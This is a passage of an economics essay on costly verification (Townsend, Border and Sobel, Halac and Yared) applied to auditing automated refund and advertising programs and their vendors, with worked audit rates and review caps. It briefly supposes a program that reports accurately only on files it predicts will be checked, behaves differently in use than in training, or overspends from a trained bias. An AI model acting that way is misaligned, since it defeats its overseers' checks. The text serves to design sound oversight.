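When k is 0.1, other contracts do worse. If the lender took only 80 percent of a defaulting borrower's income, the face value would have to rise to 0.50. The lender would then check half the loans instead of 44 percent, and the borrower's average income would fall from 0.156 to 0.150. If the lender instead took a fixed share of every borrower's income, it would have to check every loan. The share would have to be 80 percent, and the borrower would keep 0.100 on average.

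The share checked rises with k because the lender has to recover the cost of the checks as well as the 0.3. That takes a higher face value, which causes more defaults, and each extra default needs another check. Doubling the cost of a check from k = 0.1 to k = 0.2 nearly triples the spending on checks.

When k is above about 0.225, no face value lets the lender expect to recover enough to make the loan. The most the lender can expect to recover is (1 − k)²/2, at a face value of 1 − k, because any higher face value adds more to the cost of checks than to repayments. Just below this limit on k, the lender checks more than three quarters of the loans, while just above it there are no loans to check.

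This example uses a simple contract and loan size, but the limit on lending is not unique to it. Williamson, in *Costly Monitoring, Loan Contracts and Equilibrium Credit Rationing*, also derives standard debt from costly checks, and finds that some borrowers may get loans while others who look identical do not.

### Why dearer checking can also mean less of it

Townsend's own example gives the opposite result. A risk-neutral insurer offers a policy that breaks even on average. The insured person's income is uniformly distributed, and a check costs a fraction λ of the payout. When λ is zero, the policy covers every loss and every report is checked. As λ approaches 1, the range of reports that are checked shrinks to nothing.

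He gives no figures for values in between, but they are easy to work out for a particular case. Suppose that income again runs from 0 to 1, that the insurer has ample funds, and that the insured person's utility is the logarithm of what they have left to spend (a standard way to represent risk aversion). The share of cases with a check is then:

| Cost of a check, as a share of the payout | Share of cases checked |
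|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 37% |

If checks become more expensive, the insured person can buy less insurance. A higher deductible leaves them with more risk but avoids the checks that were least worth paying for. The borrower in the loan example cannot make a similar adjustment, because the lender needs 0.3 whatever a check costs. The only way to cover more expensive checks is to raise the face value.

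So the difference comes mainly from whether the parties can scale back what the checks support. The two examples also measure the cost differently, one as a fixed amount per check and the other as a share of the payout, but the loan example alone shows the effect of scaling back. Suppose that when k reaches 0.2, the borrower takes a smaller loan and the lender needs to recover only 0.2. The face value falls to 0.31, so the lender checks 31 percent of the loans, compared with 37 percent under the larger loan with free checks. Gale and Hellwig find that borrowers invest less when costly default is possible than they would if the lender could see their income for free.

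Townsend suggests in a footnote that the link between more expensive checks and a smaller range of checked reports might hold more generally. It may well hold for insurance, but the loan is a counterexample, so it can't hold for every contract in this class.

The refund desk with honest scores is like the insurance example, because the shop could let a few more errors through when reviews became more expensive.

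### Paying the vendor of an automated system

Lemma 2.1 applies directly to writing a vendor's contract. Suppose the shop pays the vendor $1 for each simple case that the program settles alone and $2 for each complex one, and only the vendor knows which is which. If nobody checks these cases, the shop should expect the vendor to call all of them complex. The shop can either pay one price for every unflagged case or check the claims of complexity. Asking the program for more detail about the cases won't help, because the vendor can distort the detail too.

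This applies to anything the reporter cares about, not just money. The shop might pay refunds immediately when the reported risk is under 2 percent and hold them for a day when it is between 2 and 10 percent. If the vendor earns a bonus for speed, it will rarely report 3 percent. If the vendor doesn't care about speed, the shop can safely use the report to decide how long to wait. Unflagged cases therefore need the same treatment only in ways that matter to the reporter, and a shop has to know what those are before it can rely on an exception.

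The treatment also needs to be equal only over the relationship as a whole, not in each period. Attar and Campioni describe a 1990 model by Chang in which a firm repays over two periods. A firm that avoids a check in the first period can pay less then and more later, but the total it owes is the same at every unchecked income. A vendor could likewise have some choice over when it receives its fees without gaining a reason to misreport, as long as their total value stayed the same.

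The second condition in the lemma is easier to overlook. Townsend's borrower asks for a check because it lets him pay less than the full amount. A vendor paid only for the cases its program closes has no such incentive, because it loses a fee every time it flags a case. If nobody reviews unflagged cases, the vendor does best by never flagging anything, however low the shop sets the threshold.

The shop could fix this by paying at least as much for a justified flag as for a case the program settles alone. But it would then have to recognise unjustified flags, or the vendor might flag everything. That is feasible if the program flags a file for a missing photograph, because the clerk can see whether it is missing. It is much harder if the program flags a file for a reported 12 percent risk of error, because the clerk can't tell from a single file whether the figure was honest. I expect the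 lemma to be more useful for flags based on facts a clerk can verify than for flags based on risk scores.

Costly state verification fits requests better than warnings. A customer who claims a 60-dollar loss wants money, and a program that asks to pay a refund above its approval limit needs permission. Both have a reason to ask for the review. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) connects such limits to debt. An agent under a cap takes the smaller of its preferred action and the cap, just as a borrower pays the smaller of their income and the face value of the debt. The mathematical form is the same, although Jia's model does not include verification.

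### When review becomes more expensive

The loan example also applies to an organisation that has to recover the cost of review from the automated work. Suppose an in-house unit runs the refund program and knows how much the program saves each month, an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars. The firm needs to get back an average of 30,000 dollars a month to cover its spending on the program. It sets a monthly target, lets the unit keep any savings above the target for its own budget, and audits the accounts whenever the unit reports savings below the target.

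If an audit costs 10,000 dollars, the target has to be about 44,000, and the firm audits 44 percent of the months. If the cost rises to 20,000 dollars, the target rises to 60,000 and the firm audits 60 percent of the months. Once an audit costs more than about 22,500 dollars, the firm can't cover its costs with any target and should stop delegating the work on these terms. More frequent audits can therefore be a sign that the arrangement is close to becoming unworkable, rather than that the firm has become stricter.

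This is a check on a month's accounts rather than on a single refund. For single refunds, the falling pattern seems more likely, because a shop usually pays for its own clerks and can choose to tolerate more errors.

The cost of review can also affect whether a principal delegates without changing the terms of the contract. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal gives an agent a share of the revenue from a task, and the agent chooses which language model to use and how much to spend on it. The principal pays a constant cost for verification, as might be the case with a mathematical proof or code with automated tests. The agent's choices don't depend on that cost, so the best revenue share doesn't either. A higher cost only lowers the principal's profit, until contracting is no longer worthwhile.

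Similarly, if a shop's refund desk had honest scores and had to keep uncorrected errors below 250 a day, it would need the same number of reviews at 8 dollars each as at 5, as long as the shop stayed in business.

The effect of review costs on the amount of oversight depends on what else can change. If reviews become more expensive, an organization that can accept more errors or automate fewer cases will probably review less, but one that has to recover a fixed sum from an interested reporter may have to review more.

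### The assumptions behind the result

The model relies heavily on perfect checks. In the loan with k = 0.1 and a face value of about 0.44, a borrower with an income of 0.45 keeps about 0.008 after paying in full. The borrower could instead claim to have nothing, and the lender would take everything if a check exposed the lie. If checks miss one false claim in fifty, lying leaves the borrower 0.009 on average, which is slightly better than honesty. A borrower with an income of 0.8 would gain from lying only if checks were much less reliable. As checks become less reliable, lying first becomes worthwhile for borrowers just above the cut-off, because they keep very little by being honest.

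The lender must also keep the promise to check. With k = 0.2 and a face value of 0.60, a third of the checks fall on incomes below 0.2, where the check costs more than the lender recovers. The lender would rather skip those checks if it could identify them, but the contract requires them. *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* points out that the early models assume an outside court that holds everyone to the contract at no cost. Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, drops that assumption and lets the lender decide after seeing the payment. Debt is still the best contract if neither party randomises, but Lacker can't rule out better contracts with randomisation.

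Townsend's extension to many parties needs further restrictions. Each party gets its own cut-off, as a shop might set one for each vendor, but Townsend has to limit how payments to one party can depend on what happens to the others. He says he imposed these restrictions for technical reasons and hopes readers will find them as unpleasant as he does.

He is more worried about the assumption that a given report either always leads to a check or never does. He calls it "perhaps the most troublesome", because a borrower who stands to lose enough may stay honest even when a check is possible but not certain. Attar and Campioni explain that once the lender can check at random, the best contract may have neither a sharp cut-off nor a constant payment for unchecked cases.

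## Random checks on cases that were not flagged

Suppose a vendor earns a dollar for each case its program closes and nothing for each case it flags. If nobody opens the unflagged files, the vendor has no reason to flag anything. Having the clerk open some of those files at random can give the vendor a reason. Each random check costs as much as any other review, so the shop wants the lowest chance of a check that still has this effect.

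### Townsend's argument for checking by lot

Townsend uses a two-income example to show that his own always-or-never rule wastes checks. The borrower's income is either high or low, and under the rule the lender checks every claim of low income and no claim of high income. A high-income borrower who claims low income is certain to be caught, and the contract can then take everything, whereas the same borrower would keep something by being honest. Because lying leaves the borrower clearly worse off, the lender can skip a few checks on claims of low income without making lying attractive.

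The low-income borrower pays the lender the same amount with or without a check, and saves the cost of the check when there isn't one. Skipping some checks therefore makes the borrower better off without reducing the lender's income, so checking every low claim can't be the best contract.

To put numbers on it, say the two incomes are 100 and 40, the payments are 50 and 20, and a check costs 5. A borrower with 100 keeps 50 by being honest. By claiming to have 40, the borrower keeps 80 if no check comes and nothing if one does. If π is the chance of a check, a risk-neutral borrower stays honest as long as

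50 ≥ (1 − π) · 80,

which means checking at least 37.5 percent of low claims instead of all of them. Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so fewer checks are enough. If the borrower's utility is the square root of what they keep, the rate falls to about 21 percent.

For a borrower who would do anything to avoid ending up with nothing, the lender could set the rate of random checks as close to zero as it liked, but not at zero, because then lying would carry no risk. Townsend points out that there is no best contract in this case, since the lender can always do better by lowering the rate further.

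He imagines the lot being drawn from an urn or by a machine, with odds that both parties know. A refund desk would also have to draw the lot after the program reports. If the program could predict which files the clerk would open, it could report only those accurately.

### Which reports need more checks

Townsend guessed that the chance of a check should fall as the claimed income rises, perhaps to zero for the highest claims. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, proved this for a risk-neutral taxpayer and tax collector. In their model, the collector can't see a person's wealth without an audit, can't take more than the person has, and can't pay out more than it takes.

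Their example has three levels of wealth, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme for the collector is this:

| Wealth reported | Share of people | Tax | Chance of an audit | Payment if an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.00 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.20 | 0% | no audit |

A person with 3 keeps 0.80 by being honest. If they claimed 2, they would have an 80 percent chance of keeping 1, and if they claimed 1, they would have a 40 percent chance of keeping 2. Either lie would also yield 0.80 on average, so the audits are just frequent enough to remove any gain from lying. The collector nets 1.10 per person after paying for audits. If it had to audit each kind of report either always or never, it could net at most 1.00.

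The tax collector doesn't audit a report of 3, because nobody gains by pretending to be richer. At the refund desk, "this case is safe" is the report that someone could gain by making falsely, so it corresponds to a claim of poverty in the tax example. Random checks should therefore go to the cases reported as safe. The clerk opens flagged files for a different reason, which is that they contain something to correct.

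More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that someone who reports 2 and passes an audit gets the whole tax back. An honest person and a liar who both report 2 pay the same tax if they aren't audited. If they are audited, the liar loses everything, so only the honest person benefits from a lower after-audit amount. The collector can therefore raise the tax and cut the after-audit amount to make lying less attractive while keeping the honest person's average payment the same.

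The shop could pay its vendor in the same way. It could replace the dollar for every unflagged case with 20 dollars for each one that the clerk checks and finds in order, and nothing for the rest. With a 5 percent chance of a check, an honest vendor still earns a dollar a case on average. Passing a bad case now earns nothing, so even a small penalty deters it.

In principle, the shop could go further and pay 1,000 dollars with a chance of one in a thousand. Similarly, without a limit on rewards, the collector in Border and Sobel's model does best by promising ever larger rebates with ever smaller probabilities. Border and Sobel doubt that anyone would believe such promises. In their example, going beyond full rebates would add only 0.025 to the 1.10, so the collector loses little by stopping there.

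Border and Sobel also discuss work by Mookherjee and Png on taxpayers who dislike risk. Honest taxpayers of this kind still prefer to be audited. But the proof that audits become rarer as reported income rises assumes that taxpayers are neutral toward risk, and in 1987 nobody knew whether the result held without that assumption.

### How high the rate has to be

For a single vendor with one kind of bad case, the rate takes one line to derive. Let b be what the vendor gains by passing a bad case instead of flagging it, and P what it loses if the clerk catches it. With a check rate of a, passing the case is worth (1 − a)b − aP on average. The vendor has no reason to pass it when this is zero or less, so the shop needs

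a ≥ b / (b + P).

In the larger shop, a review costs 5 dollars and an uncorrected error costs 50. The program's decision would be wrong in 20 percent of requests, and the program can identify which ones. If b is 1 dollar and P is 19 dollars, the random-check rate is 1/20, or 5 percent. At that rate, the vendor flags the bad 20 percent, and reviewing them costs an average of 1.00 dollar per request across all requests. Checking 5 percent of the other 80 percent adds 20 cents, for a total of 1.20 dollars.

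Without honest flags, every file would have a 20 percent risk of error, which is above the 10 percent threshold from c/L, so the shop would have to review every file at 5 dollars a request. The vendor's information is worth up to 3.80 dollars a request to the shop if the vendor reports it honestly.

The shop has to check more cases if the penalty is smaller or if the clerk misses errors. If the clerk notices a bad case only half the time when checking it, the shop has to check twice as often to keep the risk of being caught the same. The table assumes that the clerk still corrects every flagged case, since the clerk knows from the flag that there is an error to look for.

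| Penalty, P (dollars) | Rate if checks find every bad case | Cost per request (dollars) | Rate if checks find half | Cost per request (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 1.20 | 10% | 1.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.40 | 20% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 100% | 5.00 |

In the bottom right corner, the shop is back to opening every file, and the flags save it nothing.

Checking too rarely costs the shop far more than checking too often. At a check rate of 4 percent, passing bad cases is slightly profitable, so the vendor passes all of them. The shop catches 4 percent of these and pays for the rest, for a total of 9.80 dollars a request before any penalties it collects. At 8 percent, the total is 1.32 dollars. Since nobody knows b and P exactly, a sensible shop would pay the extra 12 cents for the higher rate. With many vendors whose gains differ, the total would change gradually with the rate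 instead of jumping, but checking too often would still be much cheaper.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, build this caution into their model by assuming that reporters settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. They prove that some versions of the problem then have no exact optimum. At the refund desk, for example, a vendor facing a check rate of exactly 5 percent is indifferent and might cheat, but any rate above 5 percent could be lowered slightly and still deter cheating. In practice, the desk can set the rate slightly above 5 percent.

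The check rate also has to rise with the vendor's gain from cheating. If the vendor earns 3 dollars for closing a complicated case and the penalty is still 19, those cases need a rate of 3/22, or about 14 percent. A uniform 5 percent rate would not deter the vendor from cheating on the cases that pay the most.

Random checks are useful because the vendor would behave worse without them, but this benefit doesn't show up in the files the clerks open. On 10,000 requests a day, the clerks open 400 unflagged files, and if the deterrent works, they find nothing wrong in any of them. By the c/L rule, none of those files was worth opening, so the shop will be tempted to skip the checks.

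### What a vendor or a program can lose

Das and colleagues include the gain itself in the penalty, so their rate is the gain divided by the penalty. In one of their real examples, China fines exporters who trade without a licence between five and ten times the illicit turnover. If the turnover is the gain, an inspection rate of 10 to 20 percent would deter them. In another, Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to 100 dollars. For a 4 dollar toll, a rate of about 4 percent would be enough.

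Ordinary commercial terms in a vendor's contract can do the same. If the shop only takes back the dollar it paid for the case, P is zero and the required rate is 100 percent, because being caught leaves the vendor no worse off than an honest flag. If the vendor must also make good the shop's 50-dollar loss, the rate drops to about 2 percent. Losing a contract worth 1,000 dollars in future profit lowers it to about 0.1 percent.

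Combining huge penalties with almost no checks risks punishing honest vendors for occasional mistakes. Border and Sobel trace the idea of this combination to Gary Becker's and George Stigler's work on crime, and they rule it out in their own model by not letting the collector take more than a person has. Suppose an honest vendor's refund program is wrong about 1 percent of the cases it does not flag. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the clerks check 8 of the 8,000 unflagged files a day and find an honest mistake about once every 12 or 13 days. A shop that ended the contract at the first bad file would lose an honest vendor within about two weeks. Severe penalties should therefore require a pattern of errors, which takes more checks to establish than deterrence alone would require.

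The shop can also reduce b by paying the vendor a dollar for every justified flag, which costs 20 cents a request. The random checks cost the same when P is 19 dollars and more when P is smaller. But the payment removes only the part of the gain that comes from fees. A vendor that advertises a high rate of cases closed without human help still has a reason to avoid flags, and a shop that never opens unflagged files can't tell whether the vendor is doing so.

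An in-house unit can lose part of its budget or be put under close review. For the program itself, the nearest equivalent of a fine is a deduction from the score its developers use to train it. If a closed case adds 1 point and a bad one found on inspection subtracts 19, the 5 percent rule applies to inspections during training. The program may still behave differently in use.

### When the only penalty is a reversed decision

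Often the principal can do no more than refuse a request that turns out to be unfounded. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. Their principal has one thing to give away, such as a research grant or a new hospital, and several candidates who care only about their chance of getting it. The principal can check a candidate's claim before deciding, but can punish a lie only by choosing another candidate.

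The condition for honesty follows from comparing two chances. Let p_w be the chance of approval for the honest reporter in the weakest position, and p_f the chance of approval after a favourable report. The principal checks a share a of the cases it would approve after a favourable report. A weak reporter who lies gets through only when there is no check, so the lie succeeds with probability p_f(1 − a). Honesty is at least as good when p_w ≥ p_f(1 − a), or

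a ≥ 1 − p_w / p_f.

If favourable reports succeed 90 percent of the time and the weakest honest reporter succeeds 60 percent of the time, the principal has to check a third of the approvals. It has to check two thirds if the weakest reporter succeeds 30 percent of the time, and all of them if weak reporters never succeed.

This is the deterrence rule in another form. The gain from lying is b = p_f − p_w. Without fines, a liar who is caught loses only what an honest person in the same position would have received, so P = p_w. Substituting these into b/(b + P) gives the same rate.

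*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* shows that the checking rate therefore depends only on the reporters with the lowest chance of getting what they want, because if they have no reason to lie, nobody else does. A slight increase in their chance changes few decisions but lets the principal check everyone else less often, so the best rule gives a whole group of weak reporters the same chance instead of ranking them precisely. The principal also checks only decisive reports, meaning those without which the decision would have been different.

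If the kettle customer cares only about the average payment, the ratio applies to money as well as to probabilities. Suppose a shop pays 60 dollars for a cracked kettle and nothing for a change of mind. If its only sanction is to refuse the refund, it must check every claim of a crack. If it offered 20 dollars of credit to anyone who admitted to changing their mind, it would need to check only two thirds of those claims. The credit would usually cost more than the checks it saved, so offering it would make sense only where checks were expensive and few people changed their minds.

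Random selection plays almost no part in the best rule that Ben-Porath and colleagues find. The principal picks one favoured candidate and a threshold. If every other candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, falls below the threshold, the favoured candidate wins without a check. Otherwise the principal checks the candidate with the highest claimed value net of that cost and awards them the prize if the claim holds up. The favoured candidate is more likely to be expensive to check. The principal randomizes, if at all, only between equally good rules of this kind.

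Chen and colleagues describe the version with a single candidate. For example, suppose a fund is considering one grant application. The project's value to the fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 dollars. Only the applicant knows this value, and checking it costs 8,000 dollars.

- If the grant costs 60,000, the fund should check every claim above 68,000 and refuse all others. It gains about 5,100 dollars on average.
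- If the grant costs 30,000, the fund should approve every application unchecked. It gains 20,000 on average, compared with about 19,200 if it checked every claim above 38,000.

In both cases, the fund checks either all of the claims it relies on or none. The same applies to a program that requests permission for large refunds, if the shop's only response to a bad request is to refuse it. The shop should check all such requests above some amount or trust them all. Checking a 5 percent sample would not deter bad requests.

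The timing of the check also limits the penalty. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, the principal checks before awarding the prize. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a principal that learns the truth only afterwards and can take back only part of the benefit. With many candidates, the principal should shortlist everyone whose claim exceeds a threshold, add a fraction of those below it, and pick the winner from the list at random. Weak candidates then have less to gain by lying, because they might win honestly.

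### Adjusting the rate over time

In a long relationship, a principal that can't impose fines can still penalise a reporter by treating it worse in future. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that repeatedly allocates the same resource, as an organisation might allocate computing time among its teams. The planner doesn't know in advance how much the teams tend to value the resource. It can audit a winner only after the award and can't take the award back.

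If the planner audits winners at a fixed rate, the number of audits grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With Dai and colleagues' adaptive method, the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the total loss from giving the resource to the wrong team stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The planner estimates how often each team would win if everyone were honest, and uses the threat of future exclusion to keep reports close to the truth. Teams can also flag an estimate they believe is biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that it is in the teams' interest to do so.

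A simpler calculation with the deterrence rule shows how a logarithm can arise. Suppose the vendor gains 1 dollar by passing a bad case, makes an average profit of 10 cents on each case, and loses all its remaining cases if caught. With N cases still to come, P is 0.10N dollars, so the rate is

a = 1 / (1 + 0.1N).

The shop needs to check 5 percent of cases when 190 remain, but only about 0.1 percent when 10,000 remain. This comes to about 70 checks over a contract for 10,000 cases and about 116 over a contract for a million. A fixed rate of 5 percent would require 50,000 checks for the million cases. Nearly all of the difference comes from the early part of the contract, when the vendor has the most to lose.

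This scheme has two drawbacks. One bad file ends the contract, which is reasonable only if honest vendors almost never make mistakes. The rate of checks also rises steeply towards the end of the contract, reaching 100 percent for the last case. A shop that plans to change vendors should therefore check more as the contract runs out, when it may be least inclined to do so. The prospect of renewal would delay this increase.

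Das and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that adaptive audits are no better than fixed ones, but they use "adaptive" in a different sense. Their principal sets its audit rates after seeing the whole distribution of this round's reports, and it doesn't build up a record on anyone. There are so many reporters that no single one can shift the distribution. Their result is relevant to a benefits agency deciding whether to change its audit rates after seeing the week's claims. A shop with one vendor is closer to the situation in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, because its vendor produces all of the reports and comes back every day.

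### Random audits of Danish taxpayers

The best evidence on random checks comes from income tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analyse an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority chose half of them at random for thorough audits and did not audit the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

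Because taxpayers were chosen for audit by lottery, the audits measured evasion among taxpayers in general, not just among those with suspicious returns. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes low evasion in rich countries mainly to third-party reports, which make cheating difficult, and much less to people's reluctance to cheat.

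The experiment also supports the idea that audits deter underreporting. Earlier audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but neither affected income that third parties reported. According to the NBER summary, announcing a high chance of an audit raised substantial revenue because people thought they were more likely to be caught.

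Danish taxpayers have money to lose, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about a vendor and weaker evidence about a program. The pattern carries over more easily. Random checks add little where the shop has a second source, such as a courier's photograph of the parcel, because it can compare reports with that source automatically. They matter most for facts that the shop can learn only from the reporter. The letters also worked by changing people's beliefs about the risk of an audit, which suggests that a shop should tell its vendor the checking rate and keep only the choice of files secret.

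### Signs that the sample is too small

Deterrence depends on the share of files that the clerks check, but measuring how many bad files go unflagged depends on the number they check. A small shop that gets 100 requests a day and checks 5 percent of the 80 unflagged files checks only 4 a day. That can be enough to keep a vendor honest. But if 2 percent of the unflagged files are bad, the shop needs about 150 checks, or more than five weeks of checking, for a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

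A clean result should always be reported with the highest error rate consistent with it. When n random checks find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. For the large shop's 400 daily checks, that is 0.75 percent, or 60 bad files a day among the 8,000 unflagged. With 8 checks, the true rate could be above 30 percent, so one day's clean sample would be very weak evidence that the rate is low.

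The shop can compare the sample's results with complaints and returned payments. If these suggest more errors among unflagged cases than the sample did, either the sample is too small or the clerks are missing errors. The shop should also count checks by type of case, because a sample of 400 may include only two or three of the large refunds on which the vendor has the most to gain.

The most direct test is to vary the rate of random checks and see whether the vendor flags a different share of cases. The shop could tell its vendor that the clerks will check 5 percent of unflagged requests with even order numbers and 10 percent of those with odd ones. Odd and even orders should contain the same share of bad cases. If the vendor flags 20 percent of the odd orders and 12 percent of the even ones, then 5 percent is too low. If it flags the same share of both, the lower rate may be enough, or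 neither rate may deter the vendor. If neither does, the clerks will find many errors in the files they check from both groups.

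## Limits on what a system may do alone, with review on request

A shop can decide which cases go to a person by capping the size of the action instead of using a risk score. The program acts alone up to the cap and must request review for anything larger. Unlike a vendor paid per closed case, a program whose planned action exceeds the cap has a reason to request review.

Suppose the shop also uses a program to buy advertising. The right amount to spend on each campaign is between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and the program can estimate it more accurately than the shop can. But its developers trained it to raise sales rather than profit, so it tends to spend too much.

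Halac and Yared study this kind of arrangement in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020). In their model, the principal can't pay or fine the reporter and can only decide what the reporter may do. The state is the right amount to spend, and a check reveals it exactly but costs the principal c. The principal first sets the rule. The reporter then decides whether to ask for a check, and afterward picks an amount the rule allows.

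The reporter prefers to spend more than the principal would, but only up to a point. In the simplest version of the model, the principal's loss from spending x on a campaign that deserves s is (s − x)²/2, while the reporter acts as if the loss were (s + β − x)²/2. The bias, β, is the amount by which the reporter overspends if nobody stops it. A program with a bias of 500 dollars would spend 800 dollars, not 1,000, on a campaign that deserves 300. Townsend's borrower, by contrast, always wants to pay as little as possible.

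If checks are impossible, the best rule is usually a cap. If they are possible, the principal can add an escape clause. The reporter may still choose any amount up to the cap, or it can ask for a check and receive exactly the right amount, as long as that amount turns out to be high enough. A reporter whose need is too small should gain nothing by asking. In the advertising example, the shop can hold such a reporter to the cap.

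### An advertising budget in numbers

In this example, the bias is 500 dollars and every right amount from 0 to 1,000 dollars is equally likely. The shop's loss is half the square of the error, with money measured in thousands of dollars, so an error of 100 dollars costs it 0.1²/2 = 0.005, or 5 dollars. An error of 200 dollars costs 20 dollars, and an error of 400 dollars costs 80.

Say the shop grants a review only when the right amount is above some line, g. Below that line the program spends the whole cap every time, because even on a worthless campaign it would like to spend 500. The best cap is therefore the average right amount among unreviewed campaigns, which is g/2. At the line itself, the cap falls short by g/2, and a review is just worth its cost when

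(g/2)²/2 = c.

This gives a line of g = √(8c), a cap of √(2c) and a reviewed share of 1 − √(8c).

| Review cost | Cap | Review granted above | Share reviewed | Cost per campaign | Cost if every campaign is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | $200 | 80% | $4.33 | $5 |
| $20 | $200 | $400 | 60% | $14.67 | $20 |
| $80 | $400 | $800 | 20% | $37.33 | $80 |

The best cap without an escape clause would be 500 dollars, and it would cost 41.67 dollars per campaign regardless of the price of a review. Adding the escape clause saves most of that cost when reviews are cheap, but very little when each review costs 80 dollars.

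The threshold for a review is twice the cap, so with a cap of 200 dollars, a campaign that deserves 300 gets neither the full amount nor a review. A review isn't worthwhile in this case because it would cost the shop 20 dollars, while the missing 100 dollars costs it only 5.

Halac and Yared derive the same formulas for a review cost c below β²/2, which is 125 dollars here. The shop loses the same amount on each campaign where a program overspends by its full bias. If a review costs more than 125 dollars, a cap with an escape clause is never the best rule in this version of the model.

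### Why the largest requests get the reviews

The first of the paper's three main results is that a cap with an escape clause beats every other rule that doesn't use random checks, provided checks are worth using and cheap enough. The main alternative is to review a middle range of campaigns and let the program spend larger amounts without review. Suppose the shop reviews campaigns that deserve between 200 and 400 dollars, and the program's objective favors spending 900 on a campaign that deserves 400. The program will skip the review if it can spend any amount between 400 and 900 without one. If the shop rules out those amounts, campaigns that deserve slightly more than 400 will get 900 or more.

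Cheaper reviews don't reduce the loss from this overspending. Once reviews are cheap enough, it is therefore better to review the large campaigns too and give each the right amount. In the example, the proof covers review costs up to about 21 dollars. For 80-dollar reviews, the table gives the best cap with an escape clause, but the theorem doesn't rule out a better rule of another kind.

The shop should never review every campaign, however cheap reviews are. With 5-dollar reviews and a cap of 100 dollars, every campaign that should get less than 200 dollars is within 100 dollars of the right amount, so the error costs less than a review would. Halac and Yared prove this more generally by starting from a rule that checks everyone and letting the reporter take the smallest justified amount without a check. A reporter accepts only if it prefers that amount to a check followed by the right amount.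 The principal values extra spending less than the reporter does, so it must also prefer the smaller amount without a check.

### When it can pay to review only middling requests

The second result is that a middle range can be the better choice when reviews cost somewhat more. Suppose the program's bias is only 100 dollars, so its overspending costs the shop 5 dollars a campaign, and a review costs 6 dollars. The best plain cap is 900 dollars, which costs the shop an average of 4.33 dollars per campaign. Adding an escape clause doesn't lower that average, but the following rule, adapted from the paper's proof, does.

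| Right amount | Reviewed? | What the program spends |
|---|---|---|
| $0–300 | No | $100 more than the right amount |
| $300–500 | No | $400 |
| $500–600 | Yes | The right amount |
| $600–700 | Yes | The right amount, plus an extra that rises from $0 to $100 |
| $700–800 | No | $100 more than the right amount |
| $800–1,000 | No | $900 |

The program may spend up to 400 dollars, or between 800 and 900, without review, but needs a review to spend between 400 and 800. This limits spending to 400 on campaigns worth 300 to 500 dollars. For a campaign worth 490, the program's target is 590, which is closer to 400 than to 800, so it doesn't jump to the higher range. The shop can therefore leave the largest campaigns unreviewed, and it reviews only a fifth of all campaigns.

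The extra money in the fourth row keeps programs from avoiding the review. On a campaign worth 650 dollars, the program's target spending is 750. If a review gave it only 650, it would spend 800 without requesting a review. Raising that amount to 700 is just enough to prevent this.

This rule costs 4.03 dollars per campaign, a saving of 30 cents. The proof holds for review costs between β²/2 and 2β²/3, or 5 to 6.67 dollars here. Halac and Yared report that several separate ranges can do better than one. For so small a saving, few shops would want to explain why 600 dollars needs approval and 850 doesn't. They would also need to know the program's bias fairly precisely, because a program with a larger bias would jump to the higher range much more often.

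### What the shop does after a review

The middle range also depends on a promise that is hard to keep, because the shop must grant 700 dollars even after a review shows that the campaign deserves only 650. The program will avoid the review and spend 800 if it predicts that the shop will break this promise.

For the third result, Halac and Yared assume that the principal still carries out every check the reporter asks for but can reset the spending limit afterwards. (Whether the principal keeps a promise to check at all is a separate problem.) Reviewing only a middle range then fails. Reporters in that range can always get the right amount by asking for a review, so to deter them, the unreviewed option above the range has to offer more money than even they want. But once a reporter has declined a review, the principal would rather cut that amount, and the reporter would welcome the cut. The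 cap with an escape clause is therefore the best rule whenever checks are worth having, whatever they cost.

The rule keeps the same form, but the number of reviews can change a lot. In the earlier example, the program has a bias of 500 dollars and each review costs 20 dollars. The shop is supposed to turn down a request for a campaign that deserves 300 dollars, because that is below the 400-dollar line. But once the review shows that 300 is right, the shop has good reason to grant it. A program that predicts this will request a review whenever the right amount is above the cap.

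| What the shop can hold to | Share reviewed | Cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The $200 cap, and refusals below $400 | 60% | $14.67 |
| The $200 cap only | 80% | $17.33 |
| Neither | Nearly 100% | $20.00 |

In the last row, the shop notices that the unreviewed campaigns deserve only 100 dollars on average, so it lowers the cap to 100. More programs then request a review, which lowers the average again, and the cap keeps falling until almost every campaign is reviewed. At 80 dollars per review, the same process would cost nearly twice as much as a plain cap, so a shop that can't keep to its rules should not offer reviews at that price.

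### Capital budgets, discounts and tariffs

Companies used rules like this long before they had AI agents. Halac and Yared cite surveys in which division managers have a budget limit and can apply for more if they document the project. They also mention sales staff who may give discounts up to a set percentage and need a supervisor's approval for larger ones, an arrangement very close to a refund program with a cap.

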